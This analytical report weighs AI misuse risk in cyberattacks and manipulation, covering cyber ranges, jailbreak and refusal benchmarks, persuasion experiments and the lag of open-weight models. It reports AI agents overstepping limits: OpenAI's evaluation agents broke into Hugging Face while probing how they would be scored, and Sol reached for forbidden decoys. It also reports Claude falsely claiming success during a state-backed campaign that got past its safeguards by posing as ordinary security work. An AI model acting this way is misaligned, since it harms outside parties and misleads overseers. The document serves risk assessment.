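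Small improvements in single skills can produce large improvements on a range. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model with a 96.3% chance of success at each step would finish the whole attack about 30% of the time (0.963^32 ≈ 0.30). Raising that chance to 98.4%, about two percentage points, would double the completion rate to about 60%. Real steps vary in difficulty and agents can often retry them, but the arithmetic helps explain why progress on ranges can look sudden.

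Progress looked very sudden in December 2026, when AISI published results from its hardest range, Zero Energy. The range simulates a research company whose network is much better protected than the one in The Last Ones, and AISI planted no route into it. AISI built the range in five months with help from a security company. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

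GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardened cyber range in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The agents received only a goal and had to work out how to reach it.

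Sol failed even though it had done well on tests of single skills. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates models' cyber abilities, compares Sol with GPT-6 Astra on several sets of short challenges.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular, challenges in network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Irregular, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Irregular, evading detection | 51% | 52% |
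| AISI, Zero Energy range | no successes | 11 of 11 completed runs |

Judged only by their network-attack scores, the two models would have seemed nearly equal. Irregular and AISI used different set-ups, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast is too large to dismiss. Scores on a test of single skills can be close to the maximum just when the ability to carry out a whole attack is changing most.

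### What the ranges leave out

Neither of the two earlier ranges has active defenders, and models are not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. Zero Energy has automated protection on its computers, but no security team, human or AI, responds to an intrusion. Its network is also small, with no real users, no cloud services and none of the old equipment typical of a large organisation. Help Net Security reports that AISI had to turn off one protective feature for technical reasons and that the software lacked the latest security updates.

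A set-up mistake also made Zero Energy easier than AISI intended, because the models could reach internal services from the start, though they had no login details. The perfect scores are therefore better evidence of what the Astra models can do once they have some access than of whether they can get it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to test two starting positions in the next version, one outside the network and one inside.

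A security team could greatly reduce a model's success rate. Suppose an attack needs 20 actions, each with a 10% chance of alerting a team that immediately expels the intruder. A model that always succeeds on an undefended network would then succeed only about 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). The flat evasion scores in Irregular's tests suggest that Astra's advantage over Sol may be smaller on a closely monitored network than on Zero Energy.

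Other features of the test make the models look weaker than they might be in practice. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI describing its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". The models could perform better with a larger budget, better software around them or an experienced person steering them. Many real networks are also less secure than the simulated one.

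The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, helped review the design of Zero Energy. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence, since attackers can choose the networks with the weakest defences.

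### OpenAI's Critical designation

By the time AISI published these results, OpenAI had already placed GPT-6 Astra in Critical, the highest risk level for cyberattacks under its framework. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not rule out that level, and on 1 September it announced that Astra had reached it. A model is rated Critical if, without human guidance, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

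Some of OpenAI's evidence came from real software. In expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and an operating system and turned them into working attacks. It also found two more during the test built from recent flaws, and OpenAI began reporting those two to the software's maintainers.

Outside testers agree that the model is dangerous but disagree on how far its abilities extend. AISI's researchers thought their findings supported the Critical designation for both Astra models. Irregular concluded that offensive use of GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but in its tests the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets (those with the strongest protection). The testers may have set different standards for "hardened", a word central to OpenAI's definition of Critical.

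The results support the designation better on the second criterion than on the first. Zero Energy comes close to directly testing a new attack from a broad goal, though with no defenders present. A browser and an operating system are important targets, but two examples don't establish that Astra could do the same to many critical systems.

### Why refusals are a blunt tool

Defenders and attackers both need to know where a network is weak and whether the weakness can be exploited, so the same software can serve both. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, several popular programs for automated attacks began as legitimate tools for testing an organisation's defences, and criminals then adopted them.

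Suppose 1,000 people ask a model to look for flaws in a piece of software, 990 to repair it and 10 to attack it. If their requests look alike, the model can either refuse everyone or help everyone. Now suppose the developer checks who they are, and 900 defenders and one attacker pass. This stops nine of the ten attackers and turns away only 90 defenders. In this invented example, the check does better because it uses information that isn't in the request.

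OpenAI uses both approaches for Astra. It first gave the model's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* reports that an earlier programme for trusted organisations tied access to identity checks and included large banks and security companies. For everyone else, OpenAI combines refusal training with filters and monitoring. It refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it considers risky, and its monitoring of high-risk users now covers more of the context around each request.

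On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's cyber abilities also rose sharply, so the result supports the view that developers can strengthen safeguards along with capability. But OpenAI wrote the test, and its announcement doesn't include a refusal rate for legitimate requests. The company did warn that at launch its safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wants and would sometimes interrupt work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

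Refusal benchmarks also miss weaknesses in access control. The NCSC found attackers using models through illegal resellers, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers can also use open-weight models, which need no account. AISI found that one such model performed about as well as Claude models released 4 to 7 months before the leading models of the day. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025.

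Restricting access to the strongest model therefore mostly delays the spread of similar abilities. Haigh expects open models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. Defenders can use the restricted model to find and repair flaws before then, but only if enough of them have access to it.

Developers also have to agree on which models need restricting. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well on various cyber benchmarks. Simulated attacks give the sceptics some support, since GPT-5.5 finished the cyber range The Last Ones as often as the first version of Mythos Preview did.

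### An espionage campaign that got past safeguards

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a few key decisions in each operation. Claude also sometimes produced false reports of success, which made it less useful to the attackers.

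A plain refusal test would not have revealed this risk, because Claude could decline every openly criminal request and still help with tasks that looked like ordinary security work. A jailbreak test would have been more informative, especially one that covered an agent's work over a long project, but it still would not have measured Anthropic's account monitoring, which ended the campaign. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in September 2025, then banned accounts and notified affected organisations while it investigated. Refusal and jailbreak benchmarks don't measure how long an attacker can operate before the developer notices.

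The ranges would also have been misleading. No model finished The Last Ones until April 2026, about seven months after Anthropic detected the campaign. Anyone who treated a complete run as the sign that AI could contribute seriously to an intrusion would have wrongly concluded, at the time of the campaign, that it couldn't yet do so. Claude didn't have to complete an attack alone, because the people behind the campaign chose the targets and intervened at key points.

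An uplift study with experienced hackers would have given a better warning. AISI did not measure uplift in Zero Energy, only what a model can do by itself, which may be well below what a skilled group can do with it.

### A breach with no malicious user

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, so there was no harmful request for a model to refuse or jailbreak for a filter to catch.

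The relevant score measures how often an agent stays within its task when the task is hard and a forbidden route is open. OpenAI built such a test after the breach, using the hardest ExploitGym tasks and decoy targets. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. If OpenAI had seen a result like Sol's before July, it would have had a clear reason to isolate its tests better. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI modelled the test on a known failure, and an agent that avoids those decoys may still overstep in a situation nobody has thought to simulate.

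There had been more general warnings, including PropensityBench, which showed in 2025 that agents under pressure often use forbidden tools. It measured the right kind of behaviour, which refusal tests do not, but it couldn't have predicted an attack on a particular company.

OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. Even if that is right, a good safety score for those products would have given no protection, because the agents were working under different conditions. A capability test run without safeguards can itself cause harm.

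In August 2026, AISI reported a milder form of this problem in its own cyber tests, involving GitHub, a platform for sharing code. AISI said it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developer's cyber filters, as testers commonly did, so the agents hadn't escaped from a closed environment.

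### Why incident counts don't give a rate of protection

Reports of AI-assisted attacks became more frequent in late 2026. The NCSC said in November that it had seen a "marked rise" since September, driven largely by automated attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, such as badly configured systems and default passwords. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but gave the typical attacker no new kind of ability.

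Most of the attacks the NCSC describes use weaker models against poor defences, while Zero Energy, one of the hardest ranges, tests whether one of the strongest models can get through good defences. The rise therefore doesn't confirm the range results, and it is little evidence about safeguards on models like Astra.

To calculate how well safeguards work, researchers would need to know how many people try to misuse a model as well as how many succeed:

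rate of protection = 1 − (successful attempts / all attempts)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 attempted attacks succeed in one year, so the protection rate is 95%. The next year, 80 of 4,000 succeed. The protection rate has improved to 98%, although the number of successful attacks has risen by 60%. Anyone who saw only the successful attacks would conclude that protection had got worse.

Nobody knows how many attempts there are. A developer can count suspicious requests to its own service, but not requests to an open-weight model on someone else's computer. Infrawatch, a security company, found automated attack software running on 8,105 machines, but such software also has legitimate users. If one developer blocks an attacker, the attacker may switch to another model. The first developer would count the block as a success even if the attack went ahead.

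The number of successful attacks is also uncertain. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. These figures cover all cyberattacks, whether or not they used AI. Over the same period, the agency's warning service told 8,500 organisations they might have been compromised. Some of those warnings were probably false alarms, but the gap suggests that many intrusions are never reported.

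Victims and governments also differ in what they disclose, even about the same attack. In late November 2026, an attack led Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take its online services down. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the government was confirming the attack was AI-enabled, while his office said only that its speed and nature suggested this. Martin (2026) adds in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that Burnham didn't explain whether AI had assisted human hackers or carried out the attack itself. A researcher compiling a list of incidents would have to guess how to classify this one and couldn't tell which model or safeguards were involved.

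Incident counts also leave out the attacks that AI helps to prevent. Defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws, and AISI's engineers used such models to check their research platform for configuration mistakes (*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*). When a defender fixes a flaw before anyone exploits it, no incident occurs, and nobody can say how many there would otherwise have been. The same models may be preventing some attacks while making others easier, and incident counts don't show which effect is larger.

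## Manipulation: measured persuasion and missing measures of protection

Manipulation leaves fewer traces than a cyberattack because people often can't tell what changed their minds, so researchers can't usefully count incidents. They can measure persuasion directly, and have done so with far more people than took part in the biology trials. They have much less evidence about whether safeguards protect people from manipulation.

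### The same request can be fair or unfair

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as a harmful form of persuasion in which the persuader deliberately bypasses or weakens the other person's ability to reason, for example by misrepresenting facts. Rational persuasion offers relevant evidence and leaves the other person free to reject it.

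The distinction makes a safety score hard to define. Someone might ask a model for messages to persuade undecided voters to support a new bypass. The request could come from a residents' group that will sign its messages or, in identical words, from a contractor with hundreds of fake accounts. Checking who is asking helps less than it does in cybersecurity, because a genuine campaign can also mislead people.

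Suppose three models each receive 100 such requests. The first declines them all, the second writes 100 accurate appeals, and the third writes 100 appeals full of invented statistics. A refusal benchmark would give the first model the best score, 100%, although it refused every honest campaigner, and would give both of the others 0%. A better score would have to account for accuracy, openness about who is speaking, and the effect on readers.

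### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments with 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

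| Persuader | Shift in agreement beyond the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 12.9 |

The 56 human debaters included four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many then practised against the AI that had beaten them, but this coaching made no statistically significant difference. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of debaters.

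The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

A fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average gift by 21p and the canvassers by 7p. This is better evidence than a change on a rating scale, though giving away part of a small bonus is very different from changing a vote or handing over savings.

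### Size, training and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*), an earlier study by the same group, examined what makes a model persuasive. The researchers had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. When they gave open models of different sizes the same conversational training, each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.8 points of persuasion. Among models that companies had trained with their own methods, the increase was only 0.3 points and could have been zero.

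Post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text, mattered more than computing power. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, while even a hundredfold increase in computing power would add an estimated 3.2. Persuasiveness therefore doesn't simply reflect general capability, at least among finished commercial models. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

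The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive. With its help, a small open model went from about 6 points to 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o. Someone with modest resources could do the same without encountering a leading developer's safeguards.

The most persuasive set-ups tended to be less accurate. Overall, automated checks rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to argue with facts and evidence, and 78% when it was told to use another strategy. Falsehood itself didn't seem to persuade people, though. Telling one model to invent information made its claims less accurate but no more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims.

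Training open models on examples of successful conversations raised their accuracy by almost five percentage points without a detectable change in persuasiveness, so a developer might be able to make a persuasive model more honest without making it less persuasive. If the developer doesn't, listeners can't be relied on to notice the false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had made things up.

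### Counting manipulative tactics

Unlike those two projects, a study by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind was designed to measure manipulation. It comprised nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro. In one condition, the model was told to pursue a hidden goal using specific manipulative tactics. In another, it was given the hidden goal but no such tactics, and was told not to deceive. A control group read information cards, which also favoured one side.

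The researchers counted how often the model used manipulative tactics and measured how far people's beliefs and behaviour changed. More frequent use of the tactics did not consistently predict more change. This is a problem for automated benchmarks that score a model by its manipulative phrases, because a model that uses fewer might change just as many minds. The results also varied by country and subject. The model was least effective on health, according to Google's summary of the work, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026).

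Akbulut and colleagues call the measure of success persuasive efficacy, not manipulative efficacy, because it counts any change in belief or behaviour, whether a fair argument or an unfair tactic caused it.

### Willingness to try

Another kind of test measures whether a model will attempt harmful persuasion. FAR.AI's Attempt-to-Persuade Eval has 600 topics, ranging from matters of taste to recruitment for terrorism. The tested model is told to persuade a simulated user, and another model judges whether it tries. In *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), which introduced the test, GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 56% to 74% of the clearly harmful topics, depending on which models played the user and the judge.

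Ordinary refusal tests had missed this. Leading models refuse almost every direct request for help with a serious crime, according to Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, but many would readily try to persuade someone else to commit one. In February 2026, these researchers reported results for newer models on the clearly harmful topics:

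| Model | Attempts, low reasoning setting | Attempts, high reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | about 0% | about 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 0% | about 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 90% | about 25% |

The older Gemini 2.5 Pro made attempts on 35% of these topics, so its more capable successor was much less safe at the low setting. GPT and Claude models became both more capable and safer. As with resistance to jailbreaks, much seems to depend on the developer. The newer Gemini's two results also show that a single score may be a poor measure of safety for a model with adjustable settings.

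The topics in that table are the easy part of the problem because nobody can legitimately campaign for them. On conspiracy theories and undermining human control of AI, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 declined only 15% to 20% of the time. The test also records attempts to persuade, not successes, because researchers can't ethically try to talk real people into terrorism. Models may behave better when they aren't told to persuade. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) found that a small open model made no attempts to persuade on clearly harmful topics in its first reply, even when the researchers steered it towards a malicious persona.

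### When models persuade other models

Shanghai AI Laboratory avoids the ethical problem by using models as the audience. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested ten new models this way and reported a mitigation that, in the best case, reduced opinion-shift scores by 62.36% without harming general capabilities.

The 62% figure comes from tests on the opinions of models, not people. The laboratory describes the mitigation as training against "persuasion vulnerabilities", which suggests that it makes a model harder to persuade. That could be useful for an AI agent that negotiates or reviews other agents' work. It wouldn't stop the same model from persuading a person, so counting the 62% in a risk index as a gain in safety against manipulation would confuse protection of models with protection of the public.

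### Two developers, two decisions

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for a tracked risk: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The announcement doesn't specify which of these persuasion fails. Persuasion most likely fails the last one, because opinions usually change slowly and can change back. It is less likely to fail on measurability, now that experiments can detect differences of a few points.

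OpenAI deals with persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. It argued that many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by thezvi, quotes this passage and considers the removal a serious loss.

The subject has since returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Harmful manipulation is one of the framework's four systemic risks and the only one without capability tiers. For this risk, OpenAI considers monitoring after release more suitable than testing models beforehand. There is a case for this, because an influence operation shows up in patterns across many accounts and not in a single reply. But outsiders can't check the monitoring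 as they could check a test.

By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. In the April 2026 edition of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google would then need a safety case before releasing the model to the public. It still labels the threshold exploratory, and recommends only moderate security against theft of such a model because the harm would develop slowly and society has its own defences. Both companies may therefore see manipulation as a slow-moving risk, but only Google has made it a reason to withhold a model from public release.

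Google's published results are for Gemini 3 Pro, which is no longer its newest model. In November 2025, the company reported that the model attempted manipulation more often than its predecessors, but saw no evidence that it was more successful. Kowal and colleagues object that the odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled on average, with margins of error too wide to establish a difference. They think the model probably was more effective. The doubling makes that a reasonable guess, but the data are also compatible with no change.

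Other developers may be following Google's example. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) treats harmful manipulation as a capability to assess alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

### From a changed answer to harm at scale

None of these experiments compared people who talked to a protected model with people who talked to an unprotected one. King notes that Google's study did not test safeguards, which the company examines separately. Hackenburg and colleagues came closest to measuring a protection when they limited the AI's response speed and length to find out why it was persuasive. The limit reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, or roughly 30%, but it would be a poor safeguard because it would also make the chatbot much less useful for everyone else.

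Evidence on persuasion is much stronger, but it comes mostly from paid participants who read what their partner wrote. The effects also fade. At a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared for both.

A campaign's effect on average opinion depends as much on the share of people who stay for a full conversation as on how persuasive the model is. Suppose a campaign messages a million people and 2% stay. If the experimental results carried over, the average opinion across the million would move by about 0.26 points at first (0.02 × 12.9) and 0.04 points several months later (0.02 × 1.9). Doubling either the share who stay or the model's persuasiveness would double both figures. The experiments can't show how many people would stay without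 being paid, or whether repeated conversations would keep the effect from fading.

They also leave out how many people a model can reach. A canvasser can hold only a few conversations at once, while a model can hold thousands. A model no more persuasive than the canvassers could therefore influence far more people without scoring any higher on persuasion.

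## Whether safety gains offset capability gains

Virology scores, persuasion effects and refusal rates are measured in different units, so researchers can't subtract one from another. To compare capability gains with safety gains, they have to express both as changes in the chance that an attempt at misuse succeeds.

### The break-even condition

Let b be the share of people attempting misuse who get past a model's safeguards, and let u be the rise in their chance of success when they do. Then

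added risk per attempt = b × u

A new model lowers this risk only if b shrinks by a larger factor than u grows.

In an invented example, people have a 1% chance of success without AI. An old model raises this to 1.4%, and half of those who try get past its safeguards. A new model raises it to 3%, and a tenth get past its safeguards.

| | Chance with the model's help | u (points) | b | b × u (points) | Average chance |
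|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.4% | 0.4 | 50% | 0.2 | 1.2% |
| New model | 3% | 2.0 | 10% | 0.2 | 1.2% |

The help grew fivefold and the share of attempts getting through fell to a fifth, so the two changes cancel out. The public would be no safer, even though the developer could truthfully report that it now stops 90% of attempts instead of 50%.

The estimated change in risk from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra depends heavily on u. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, the share of requests the model didn't refuse fell from 41% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra, a factor of 4.8. If those shares approximate b, the risk per attempt fell as long as Astra gives an attacker less than 4.8 times as much help as Sol. Scores on Irregular's network-attack challenges rose only from 94% to 100%, which suggests that the increase in help is below that limit. Results on the hardened range Zero Energy,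 which Sol never solved and Astra solved in every completed run, suggest a much larger increase. Neither test measures how much a person gains from using the model, so it isn't yet clear whether the risk per attempt fell.

The evidence on b is also indirect. The UK AI Security Institute needed 10 minutes to break one system's biological safeguards and more than 7 hours to break a later one's, but these times measure effort, while b is the share of attackers who get past the safeguards. If most attackers give up within five minutes, both systems stop them and b hardly changes. If most would persist for an hour and were as skilled as the institute's experts, b would fall from nearly everyone to nearly no one.

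The formula also assumes that the people who get past the safeguards are typical attackers. Suppose 90 of 100 attackers are novices, who would gain 1 percentage point from the new model, and 10 are experts, who would gain 11. The average gain is 2 points, as in the table. But if the safeguards stop all the novices and none of the experts, the added risk per attempt is 1.1 points (0.1 × 11), more than five times the 0.2 in the table. Safeguards that mostly stop the least skilled people therefore protect less than the formula implies.

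### When refused users switch models

So far, the example assumes that people who fail to get past the safeguards go without AI. Suppose instead that they turn to an unprotected open-weight model that raises their chance of success to 1.4%. The average chance with the new model becomes

0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 1.4% = 1.56%

so safeguards that broke even no longer do. If only half of those refused switched, the average would be 1.38%.

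Even perfect safeguards on the new model would bring the average down only to 1.4%, because everyone would then use the open-weight model. The developer of the restricted model can't reduce the risk below that level by improving its own filters. It can only affect the additional risk that comes from its model being better than the alternative:

additional risk = b × (u − s)

Here s is how much the open-weight model raises the chance of success, which is 0.4 percentage points in the example. The new model adds 0.1 × (2 − 0.4) = 0.16 points, raising the chance from 1.4% to 1.56%.

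Safeguards can still prevent a lot of harm while the restricted model is ahead. Suppose 100 people a month attempt misuse, and the open-weight model's success rate stays at 1.4% until it suddenly catches up. Compared with an unprotected release, safeguards that stop 90 of the 100 prevent about 1.4 successful attacks a month (90 × 1.6%), or about 6 over a four-month lead and 10 over a seven-month lead. Once the open-weight model catches up, the safeguards no longer prevent attacks by people willing to switch to it.

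### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier leader unless the leader is clearly better after allowing for error in the scores. If the open-weight model has to score higher than the leader, the average lag is six months.

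Two government institutes have identified earlier closed models with results similar to those of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. The comparisons appear in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* adds an October estimate for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

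| Measurement | Open-weight model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, general capability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates agree fairly well given that the tests differ. AISI considers its range result weaker evidence than its short-task result because it has fewer ranges. It also warns that the lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will soon match the large jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

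The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. The forum post *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's estimate, the lag would be nearly eight months instead of four. But the post also notes that outside companies sometimes run open-weight models badly, which makes the gap look larger than it is.

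A model's ranking can depend on the benchmark. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which tests finding known flaws, but trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests turning flaws into working attacks. At the time, Z.ai was giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. By October, Epoch AI ranked it the top open-weight model for cyber skills, so the restriction can't have lasted long.

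None of these estimates covers biology or chemistry separately. The general lag of four months may not apply to virology, where a model's training data may matter more than its overall ability.

Some evidence suggests that attackers use open-weight models. Axios reports that researchers at Dream, a security company, found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This doesn't show that the attackers had first tried a protected model and failed, which an estimate of switching would require.

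### Removing safeguards and filtering training data

The example treats the open-weight model as unprotected, which is nearly true against a determined user. Refusal training is the only one of the usual safeguards that stays with a model when someone downloads it, and AISI says that people with the parameters can often reverse this training easily.

Many users wouldn't need to remove GLM-5.2's refusal training to misuse it. CAISI found that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used a publicly known jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks and contained no openly malicious request. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the comparison. CAISI tested the model with its refusal training intact, so these results show only how easily people can misuse it through ordinary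 requests.

A developer can instead try to keep hazardous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data. A filtered model would be less useful to an attacker even after someone removed its refusals. In the example, if filtering lowered the chance of success with the open-weight model from 1.4% to 1.1%, the average would fall from 1.56% to 1.29%.

Even after filtering, someone could supply the missing material in a prompt or train the model on it. In cybersecurity, much of what an attacker needs is ordinary programming knowledge, so removing it would make the model worse at legitimate work. Filtering a new model's training data also doesn't affect older models that people have already downloaded. AISI thinks that training methods could meaningfully reduce the risk from open-weight models, especially when combined with other measures, but that no current approach guarantees safety.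 This is a general judgement and doesn't measure how well filtering works.

### Does an old capability still do harm?

One objection is that the example exaggerates the danger from open-weight models because it assumes that an old ability stays as useful to attackers. If defenders use the lag to fix the flaws that the leading model can find, an open-weight model with the same ability will arrive too late to exploit them. If better defences reduce the chance of success with the open-weight model to 1.1%, the average falls to 1.29%, as it did with filtering.

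The objection is strongest for software that updates itself, but even there defenders may not be quick enough. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can exploit it until the update reaches users. This evidence covers only one browser, and delivering fixes sooner after publishing them would help. Still, a lag of several months doesn't by itself mean that defenders will be ready.

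Open-weight models can also help defenders adapt. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the breach by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a research organisation, says this is overstated because a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

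Both can be right about different organisations. A technology company with its own security engineers may benefit from a new model within days, while a hospital may still be running old equipment years later. In biology, adaptation may require new vaccines, better screening of DNA orders or stronger health systems, so an open-weight model could stay dangerous for much longer than in cybersecurity.

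### Following an attack stage by stage

To estimate u, researchers have to work out how a model changes the chance that a whole attack succeeds. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage, as Anterola and colleagues do, also sets a limit on how much help at any one stage can achieve:

largest possible increase = 1 / (present chance of success at that stage)

If attackers already complete the planning 90% of the time, even perfect help with planning can multiply their overall chance of success by at most 1.11. If only 5% of those who finish planning can carry out the plan, help at that stage could multiply the overall chance by up to 20. Carrying out the plan is therefore the stage that most limits attackers' success.

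The success rate for each stage must be the rate among people who completed the earlier stages. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled enough to complete both of two stages, and the other half can complete neither. The average success rate at each stage is 50%, and multiplying the two rates gives 25%. But everyone who completes the first stage also completes the second, so the true chance of completing both is 50%. Multiplying average success rates can therefore make an attack look much harder than it is for a skilled group.

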